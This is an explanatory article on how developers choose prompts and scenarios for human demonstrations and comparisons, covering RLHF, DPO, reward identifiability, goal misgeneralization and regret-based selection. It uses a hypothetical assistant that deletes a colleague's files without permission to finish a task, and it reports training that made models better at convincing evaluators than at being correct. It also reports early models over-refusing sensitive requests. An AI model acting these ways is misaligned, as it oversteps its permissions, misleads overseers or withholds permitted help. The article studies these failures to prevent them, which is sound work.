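# Choosing the situations in which to collect human demonstrations or feedback

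## What is collected, and why the choice of situation matters

Many AI systems learn partly from people, who show the system how to do a task or judge what it has done. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system to fit their demonstrations or judgements. Each of these is made in a *situation*, meaning a prompt, starting state or scenario. For a chat assistant, the situation is a user's request; for a robot arm, it might be a table with a cup in a particular spot. A system in use will face far more situations than people have time to look at, so whoever trains it has to choose which ones to show them. The methods for choosing come from survey statistics, the design of experiments and machine learning.

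*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules, though people can often still judge a particular case. Developers therefore ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and have the AI system act to do well by that model. Books and the internet can supply knowledge of the world, but human answers are needed to separate the good patterns from the bad. Irving and Askell expect those answers to be scarce, because people are slow and expensive compared with computers. They add that the questions have to change as the system learns new kinds of action, because the model is accurate only where it has applicable data to generalise from.

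### Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

Each unit of human input is a *label*, and labels come in three main forms. A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing the task, such as writing the ideal reply to a prompt or driving the route. In a *comparison*, a person picks the better of two behaviours in the same situation. A *rating* is a score for a single behaviour.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant built on the language model GPT-3, involved all three. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. The demonstration set had about 13,000 training prompts. For the comparison set, which had about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time. They used a scale from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons, but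 comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, so they had to treat each prompt's comparisons as one block. This is an early hint that a model learns less from 36 comparisons in one situation than from 36 spread over many.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its research programme on the assumption that for many tasks a person can evaluate an outcome more easily than produce it. Leike and colleagues grant exceptions, such as bare yes-or-no questions. Demonstrations demand more of the person, who must know roughly how to do the task well, and a system that copies them seldom performs much better than the demonstrator. Leike and colleagues also note that people do poorly at training systems with direct numerical rewards, even though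 ratings look like the most informative kind of label. This is partly because the scores people give depend on how the system currently behaves.

### From labels to behaviour

The most direct way to use demonstrations is to train the system to imitate them. The developer adjusts the *policy* (the rule that determines how the system acts; for a language model, the model itself) until it gives the demonstrated behaviour a high probability. Language-model developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

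Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the problem by starting from good behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as a case where this helps, because a driver trades off several aims at once and would struggle to write down their exact weights. Its method treats the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features.

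Comparisons feed a different pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a *reward model*, which takes a situation and a behaviour and returns a score. The link between scores and human choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that a person prefers A to B the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

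Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, of people will pick A. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the prediction at 73%, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

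Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model therefore replaces human feedback in situations that no person has judged, and any errors in its scores there directly affect what the policy learns.

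Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model. Its derivation is short. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that relation for the reward gives

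r(answer) = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

A comparison concerns two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The developer can therefore use the probability ratios in place of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. Liu and colleagues think an explicit reward model can still work better when labels are scarce or the preference model is somewhat wrong. Both methods still depend on which situations people labelled.

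### Why labels leave values open

Suppose one reward function scores an answer by its helpfulness alone, and another starts from the same score but subtracts 4 points if the assistant broke a rule to get the job done. No rule is at stake in requests for recipes or cover letters, so both functions give every answer the same score and predict the same human choices, and even a million more comparisons of recipes would not distinguish between the two.

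Suppose the assistant now has to clear space in a shared folder but lacks permission to delete a colleague's files. Deleting them anyway finishes the job and earns 3 points for helpfulness, while stopping to ask earns 1. On helpfulness alone, deleting scores 2 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of people will prefer it. With the 4-point penalty, deleting scores −1 and the prediction falls to 12%. The labels on recipes fit both scoring functions perfectly, so a system trained on them could end up competently pursuing the wrong one, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

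Ng and Russell had already found a form of this problem in demonstrations, where a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. They called it degeneracy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) worked out how much remains undetermined about the reward even with infinite data, for both demonstrations and comparisons. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) still calls the problem the primary obstacle to wider uses of learned rewards.

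A good part of the ambiguity does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every answer's reward within a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data pin the reward down well enough if the developer only wants the best policy in the environment where the data came from. (Perfectly consistent comparisons are an exception. They reveal only the order of preference, whereas Bradley-Terry noise also reveals its strength: people choose a much better option more often than a slightly better one.)

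Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the training environment perfectly and still take any values in a new environment wherever actions have different consequences. The result holds for a broad class of data when rewards may depend on what an action leads to. They remark that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

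Experiments on language models support this. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same labels for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were about equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source as the labels. For example, the mid-sized models for judging helpfulness averaged 68.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. When picking the best of 16 answers, however, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. Near-ties could explain some of that disagreement, but they don't as easily explain why models with other pretraining seeds scored the chosen answers markedly lower, or why the gap did not shrink with model size. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar spread among ten reward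 models that shared both their labels and their frozen base model. The spread remained when the researchers looked at differences in score between answers, so it can't be due to a constant added to all of a model's scores, which wouldn't affect how the model ranks answers.

Where the collected data leaves a gap, a reward model's leanings come in part from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, follow up an earlier finding about two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own pairs under identical settings on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data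 narrowed the difference in how the two models in a pair ranked words about relationships and words about achievement, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the result is evidence against relying on volume. The comparisons weren't chosen to bear on these values, so the study doesn't show how well a smaller, more targeted set would work.

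What a model learns from human labels does carry over to some situations that people never judged. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. It also went along with false premises in questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was because the training set had too few such questions. They did not track either behaviour quantitatively or test this explanation. Leike and colleagues suggest widening the training distribution to include all relevant cases, but this requires already knowing which cases are relevant.

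### Situation, behaviours, person

Collecting a comparison involves deciding which situation to present, which behaviours to compare in it, and which person to ask. Suppose a user has missed a dose of medicine and asks whether to take a double dose. If both candidate answers recommend calling a pharmacist, the label will mostly reflect a preference about tone, but if one of them says "yes, go ahead", it will reflect a judgement about safety. A pharmacist and a layperson may choose differently in either case.

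The choice of prompts and the choice of answers to compare interact, which is one reason they get confused. In the standard statistical treatment that Liu and colleagues set out, a comparison is highly informative when the two answers differ strongly in their features and the outcome is not close to certain, so a prompt has no such value by itself. Most experiments on choosing comparisons therefore vary the answers, alone or together with the prompts, and their results are weaker evidence about the choice of situations than they may seem. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, too, the reward models disagreed on new answers to familiar kinds of prompt. Demonstrations are simpler in this respect because the person supplies the behaviour.

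The choice of person also matters. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to those contractors, to the researchers who wrote the instructions, and to the customers whose prompts they used. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator jointly. To isolate the situation's effect, a study has to keep the answers and the people the same.

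### A team with 2,300 comparisons

Suppose a team training an assistant can pay for 2,300 comparisons. It keeps 300 for checking the result and trains on the other 2,000. Unless stated otherwise, one trained person compares two answers from the current assistant each time. The assistant is used in four kinds of situation. If the team drew its 2,000 prompts at random from everyday use, it could expect the following numbers.

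| Kind of situation | Share of use | Expected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 80% | 1,600 |
| Medical questions | 12% | 240 |
| Money and law | 7% | 140 |
| Tool-using tasks in which breaking a rule would help | 1% | 20 |

Only the 20 comparisons in the bottom row are relevant to the shared folder. If people agree about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did, a second person would reverse about five of them. A random check set of 300 would contain about three more such comparisons. The team also can't rely on the total number of labels to settle what these few leave uncertain, because its whole training budget is less than a sixth of the smallest set that Christian and colleagues used.

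The team could choose its situations in several ways, all starting from a *pool* of candidates:

- Random choice gives every candidate in the pool the same chance.
- Stratified sampling divides the pool into non-overlapping groups, such as the four rows above, and fixes how many labels each group receives.
- Coverage-based selection spreads the labels so that every situation that matters lies close to a labelled one.
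- Optimal design picks the set of queries that lets the team estimate a statistical model's parameters or predictions as precisely as possible.
- Selection by information gain picks the query whose answer should most reduce the team's uncertainty about a stated quantity, for instance how heavily people penalise a broken rule.

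## Deciding where the learned values must hold

Before the team can use any of these methods, it has to write down a target distribution and a loss. The *target distribution* is the mix of situations in which the assistant must behave well after training. The *loss* is the rule that weighs its failures in those situations and combines them into a single number, which training should make small.

Logs of past use are the obvious starting point for the target distribution, but future use may differ. Tool-using tasks in which breaking a rule would help make up only 1% of the assistant's present use. If the company gives it access to more files and accounts next year, that share could reach 20%, and a target distribution copied from the logs would then give these tasks too little weight.

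### Average, harm-weighted and worst-case loss

Let a perfect answer be worth 1 and a useless one 0. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy in the same situation. Suppose the team estimates its current assistant's regret and assigns harm weights as follows.

| Kind of situation | Share of use | Regret | Share × regret | Harm weight | Share × regret × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
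| Everyday requests | 80% | 0.05 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 |
| Medical questions | 12% | 0.10 | 0.012 | 10 | 0.120 |
| Money and law | 7% | 0.10 | 0.007 | 5 | 0.035 |
| Tool-using tasks in which breaking a rule would help | 1% | 0.60 | 0.006 | 10 | 0.060 |

A team that wants to reduce average loss would look first at everyday requests, which contribute 0.040 of the total 0.065. If the loss is weighted by harm, medical questions come first. Worst-case regret ignores both the shares and the weights, so under that measure tool-using tasks come first, with a regret of 0.60. The weights are a moral judgement, and changing them can change the ranking. For example, a weight of 30 for broken rules would put tool-using tasks first under the harm-weighted loss too.

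A large loss in a situation is a reason to examine it, but doesn't guarantee that labels collected there will help. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's error as depending on the number of examples from that group and the total from all groups, so a group can benefit from labels collected from other groups. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that a group's share of the training data is crucial to the model's performance on that group in some cases and makes no difference in others.

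If the team cares most about the group with the worst results, the simplest procedure is to keep taking data from whichever group is currently doing worst. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) proves that this minimises the largest group loss when the learning problem is convex, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried a version on language models in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*. With DPO on comparisons about code, other languages and science, accuracy on the worst source rose from 76.8% under uniform sampling to 79.3%, and the average also rose slightly. With supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, the worst score rose from 27.2% to 28.5%, but the average fell from 39.4% to 37.9%. In the DPO runs, the worst source changed about 31 times per thousand training steps. These experiments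 reused existing labels, so they are only indirect evidence about where to collect new ones.

Despite the paper's title, that method ranks sources by raw loss, which can be a poor guide. Suppose a user asks for next week's lottery numbers. Every possible answer is worth about 0, so a team that targets the highest loss would collect labels for a request that training cannot improve. Regret on this request is also about 0, because even the best possible policy does no better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is highest where a task is hard but solvable. One of the rival methods in the experiments by Zang and colleagues comes closer to measuring regret. It compares the loss on each source with that of a specialist model trained only on that source. It reached 80.3% on the worst source in the same DPO test, but it requires training the specialists.

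### The coin at the end of the level

The shared folder is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour. Research on goal misgeneralization has mostly concerned what happens when training contains few or no such situations.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still dodging obstacles competently.

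A computer program generated the levels, so they already varied a great deal in layout and difficulty. This variety helped the agent learn to get through new levels but did nothing to separate the two goals. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. Choosing situations for generic diversity can fail in the same way, since adding a thousand new kinds of recipe request would be like adding a thousand new level layouts.

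Another of their experiments shows why the developer has to decide what the values are before asking whether they carry over to new situations. An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. In a new maze containing a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developer cared about colour or shape, and the training data were consistent with both.

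Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They say a system misgeneralises its goal if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour there fits some other goal. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables, in which the model's turns included questions about the variables' values. When the expression was "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher's output was "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the value of the expression once all variables were known, but in every example a question came before the answer.

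They also trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Its training rewards, which came from apples and never from shields, contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

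The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) now lists goal misgeneralization as one way AI systems become misaligned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that goal misgeneralization can happen whenever a training environment is ambiguous between two goals.

### How rare is too rare?

In CoinRun, the coin either never moved or moved in at least 2% of levels. Real training data will often contain a few distinguishing situations, as the 20 comparisons the team expects do. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when there are too few of these situations.

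A level is one possible situation, in which a true goal can be compared with a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable value under the true goal. The definition counts only failures on the true goal, because the concern is a system that pursues the proxy at the true goal's expense. A *proxy-distinguishing shift* occurs when distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1.

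Real training never finds the exact optimum, so the analysis allows any policy within a small shortfall ε of it. Theorem 1 concerns training for average value, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy stays within ε of the optimum in training, but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C there. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, which make up a fraction α of training, so its average training loss is at most α.

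For the team's assistant, α is 0.01. An assistant that breaks the rule in every pressured task but is perfect elsewhere loses at most 1% of average value, even if breaking the rule makes the whole answer worthless. Theorem 1 allows this result if training stops within 1% of the best average. A second assistant might keep every rule but do worse by 0.0125 on each everyday request. Its average loss is the same (0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.01), so it is no better on average. If pressured tasks grow to 20% of use, the first assistant loses up to 0.20, while the second still loses about 0.01.

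The difference would also be hard to notice. A reward model that gets every pressured task wrong loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy on comparisons drawn from ordinary use. With 300 such comparisons and an accuracy near 73%, the standard error is about 2.6 points.

Theorem 1 shows only that the wrong goal *can* survive. Whether it survives depends on which goal is easier for the model to learn, and the theorem does not cover that.

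Theorem 2 concerns *minimax expected regret*, where an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the policy has the most regret, and training minimizes this worst-case regret. The policy can see which level it is in, so in principle one policy could act optimally in all of them and have no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has at most ε regret on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment, whatever α and β are.

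With ε at 0.01, the assistant could lose at most 0.01 on the pressured tasks themselves, so it couldn't break the rule every time unless doing so hardly mattered. If the assistant can't see everything relevant, such as whether the user owns the files, even the best single policy has some unavoidable regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

### Tests in gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so hoarding keys does little harm. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

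Training on average value left the wrong goal in place until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on them more often. In the corner game, all of these methods produced the right goal at 1%, and some at lower shares. The strongest combination also edited stored levels to make similar ones and computed each level's best possible score exactly. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

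That exact score is often unavailable, and regret-based training sometimes failed without it. The practical estimate of regret is the agent's best score so far on a level minus its current average. In the keys game, the agent seldom achieved a high score on distinguishing levels, so their estimated regret was small and the method passed over them. The version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary average-value training. Weaker regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. Replacing regret with raw value worked even worse. In most runs of the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels had cheese the mouse could not reach.

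The thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% should not be carried over to a language model. In the dish game, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the researchers marked each once, even average-value training became fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. More training also helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, average-value training in the dish game gradually recovered after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

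### Reaching the situation, and judging it correctly

Theorem 2 covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so training has to be able to reach the distinguishing ones. In the experiments, regret-based training could not find distinguishing levels when the training mix contained none and edits could not create any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, the agent learned the right goal even when distinguishing levels started at 0% of the mix. The team can do something similar by building a dummy shared folder with files that belong to someone else, but it can't as easily build a situation that depends on an unreleased tool. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

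The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. A maze program can compute the correct reward automatically, but in RLHF the reward comes from a learned model that may be wrong. If the reward model has learned only helpfulness, it may score deleting the colleague's files above stopping to ask. An assistant that deletes them would then have zero measured regret, and a search for high regret would skip the situation the team needs. People therefore have to judge some pressured tasks before the team can use a reward model to look for more.

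People can get these wrong too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. If contractors see only the message "I've freed up the space", they may well prefer it to a question about permissions. More such labels would reinforce the wrong goal, so the contractors need to see what the assistant did to the files.

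### When nobody can name the rival goal

The team knows about rule-breaking because someone thought of it. Langosco and colleagues offer some help in finding other candidates. They expect a rival goal to match the true one in training and to be easier to learn, because it either relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often. "Finish the task" and "sound confident" would both be worth checking, but a list like this will have gaps.

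*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that uses training to generate rival interpretations of the labelled data. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand could be sorting by animal or by background, and one label for a cow on sand can show which is correct. DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each of which must fit the labelled examples. On unlabelled examples from the target distribution, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer reveals little about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would be relying on the same features. The method then ranks the unlabelled examples by how far the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and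 the head that gets most of them right is kept.

With comparisons, one head might score only helpfulness, while another might also penalise broken rules. Their predictions for the shared-folder comparison would differ by 76 percentage points, so it would go to the top of the list even if nobody had named the rival goal.

In a test on photographs of birds, every waterbird in the labelled data stood against water and every landbird against land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, while an ordinary ensemble of two models, followed by the same selection step, reached 36.0%. With four labels from the target distribution, DivDis beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. It needed far fewer labels than those methods even when the labels were chosen at random, so much of the benefit came from training the heads to disagree. Training several reward models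 from different random seeds, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, may therefore not produce the alternative model that matters. DivDis did worse on a dataset of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55%, against 64% to 81% for three other methods when they could use group labels for tuning.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to the original game, using a proprietary algorithm. After exploring 50 levels with moved coins and no reward, the system produced two candidate reward functions, and a person picked the right one by looking at an example image for each. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for a policy of always moving right. An agent that pursued both candidate goals without human input got 65.4%. Unlike the standard agent, the agent that used the person's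 choice also had extra practice on the new levels, so the choice may not explain the whole gain.

In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on a reward model for language models and used a few labelled comparisons to weight each head. A head's weight is proportional to e^(−number of mistakes), so three extra mistakes cut it by about 95%. On one set of questions that an assistant should decline to answer, five labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 69.1%.

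Reweighting can't supply a value that none of the heads has learned. It raised accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 50.9% to 57.7%, whereas fine-tuning on a full set of harmlessness labels reached 73.3%. It brought no gain on four datasets where the inputs themselves had changed. DivDis has a related weakness, since it looks for disagreement only among the unlabelled examples it receives. If these are all recipes and cover letters, training won't push the heads to disagree about broken rules, and the shared folder will never come up as a query.

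## Assembling the pool of candidate situations

A selection method can only choose situations that are in the candidate pool, and every source the team could use to build that pool misses some.

### User logs

Logs record what people ask for in their own words, but rare situations are easy to miss when reading a sample. Suppose the team reads 300 randomly chosen log entries to find out what kinds of situation exist. A kind that makes up 1% of use will appear three times on average, but has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of being missed. A kind that makes up 0.1% of use has a 74% chance of being missed, and the team would have to read about 3,000 entries to reduce that to 5%.

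These figures assume independent draws, but a few heavy users can supply many of the prompts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one customer. The remaining prompts still reflected what customers wanted from a text generator. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and contractors marked only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for a moral judgement.

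Logs also can't contain requests that nobody makes yet. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask contractors to write the first ones. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for demonstrations, though many of these reused an instruction with different examples, so there were fewer distinct instructions than prompts. Once early versions of InstructGPT were in use, customers supplied most of the prompts for comparisons.

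A team without its own logs might use a public dataset. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested how much these datasets differ. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a chatbot conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They also tested whether it could tell two datasets apart after matching them on topic, task, style of follow-up and length. Matching lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

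The team could therefore reweight a public log until medical questions made up 12% of it, as they do in the team's own use, and still have medical questions that differ from those its users ask. Some of the differences the classifier detects may be harmless differences in style. But Suh and Chang also found that when two collections were easier to tell apart, a model trained to imitate the users in one did worse on the other. Whether the same holds for reward models is an open question.

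### A warning from energy-saving trials

Field experiments show that a convenient sample can mislead even when it is very large. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a programme in which the company Opower mails households a report comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The programme went through 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The first ten trials covered 508,000 households, and in them the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7%.

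Allcott used the household data from those ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The actual average was 1.26%. One method of adjustment gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high. The other was 0.66 points too high, which was worse than making no adjustment. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had more of them, so the second method raised the prediction when it should have lowered it.

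The early sites were unusual in ways that made the reports work well there. Utilities in environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Allcott points out that this was a sensible way to run the programme, but it made the early results a poor guide to the later ones.

The trials measured the effect of a letter, so they are only indirect evidence about learned values, but an assistant's logs can go wrong in the same way. Its first testers might mostly work alone on their own files, so a rule about colleagues' files would rarely come up. Ten times as many logs from the same testers wouldn't help, and the team would need to draw its sources at random from everywhere the assistant will be used, or deliberately choose them for breadth.

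### Prompts that people write to order

A developer can pay people to write the kinds of prompts that the logs lack. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two sets that Anthropic collected this way. For the helpful set, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help with any text task they liked and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. At one point roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the tasks were mostly ones that occurred to a small group.

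For the red-team set, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes a related Anthropic collection, records an instruction to "make the AI behave badly". This kind of probing finds requests that ordinary testers would never send. It is less likely to find cases like the shared folder, where the user means no harm and the temptation to break a rule comes from the task itself.

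In a conversation, the rule for choosing a reply also determines which situations come next. When Anthropic collected its red-team set, the conversation always continued from the more harmful reply, so beyond the first turn the data contained no examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests. The researchers believed this was part of the reason that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

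The wording of the request to prompt writers also affects which situations enter the pool. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries for six conversations each. Two could be about anything, two had to concern something that mattered to the person or represented their values, and two had to concern something controversial where they lived. These instructions significantly changed the topics people raised. A one-sentence instruction is therefore an easy way to change the pool, though changing the topics doesn't necessarily improve the reward model.

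*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that combines prompts fixed by the researchers with prompts written by the annotators. The fixed prompts let many people judge the same situation, and at least ten people did so for each of 2,582 prompts. The annotators' own prompts bring the dataset closer to real use.

Their main experiment held the prompts constant and varied how the candidate answers were generated. They used PRISM's prompts to try to teach models to favour particular values, such as traditional or secular ones, and a language model picked the preferred answers. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. When they instead asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the win rate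 rose to around 70–90%.

If the team's assistant always deleted the colleague's files, the shared folder would pose the same problem, and the team would have to request one answer that deletes the files and one that stops to ask.

### What recent collections contain

Developers now publish little about their own prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their practices, found no further information on how Anthropic selected prompts after its 2022 work. Public collections are better documented. The largest in the table below is SynPref-40M, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled from more than 40 public sources.

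| Collection | Source of the prompts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, comparisons for training | Customers (26,584) and contractors (6,623) | 33,207 prompts |
| Anthropic, helpful | Crowdworkers' own requests | About 118,000 comparisons |
| Anthropic, red-team | Crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harm | About 44,000 comparisons |
| PRISM | Participants' own, under three instructions | 8,011 conversations |
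| Community Alignment | Researchers' fixed prompts and annotators' own | 233,319 comparisons |
| SynPref-40M | More than 40 public datasets | About 40 million pairs |

Over 99% of SynPref-40M contains prompts or answers written by language models, over 95% is in English, and about 74% has low controversy. A pool like this inherits the gaps of the datasets that went into it. Some newer collections were designed to fill particular gaps. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects prompts and preferences from people using chatbots in French.

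### Scenarios that models write

Language models can write prompts far more cheaply than people can. In 2022, Anthropic showed a model about ten human requests at a time and asked it for more. It added 369,000 of the generated prompts to 137,000 existing ones for reinforcement learning, and found that training was about equally efficient on both sets. This method makes the pool larger, but because the model imitates its examples, the new prompts are unlikely to cover kinds of situation that the examples lack.

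A list of categories gives the developer more control. In *TaP* (2025), two models wrote 27,715 and 50,929 prompts from the same taxonomy, and the two sets had a very similar spread across 12 disciplines. The list still has to contain the right categories. A list of disciplines, for example, has no category for situations in which breaking a rule would help. Much can also vary within a category, as the matched collections in Suh and Chang's experiment show.

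Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write situations in which two good principles conflict. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forced a trade-off, then two variants in which the user favoured one of the two values. In one example, the user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without any caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios.

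### Finding ambiguous situations through disagreement

To find the hard cases among these, the researchers had twelve models from four developers answer the scenarios. An automated rater scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) for each value in the pair. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for whichever value gives the larger figure. For example, six ratings of 5 and six of 2 give a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold for "high" disagreement. After the researchers thinned out similar scenarios, 43,960 with high disagreement remained.

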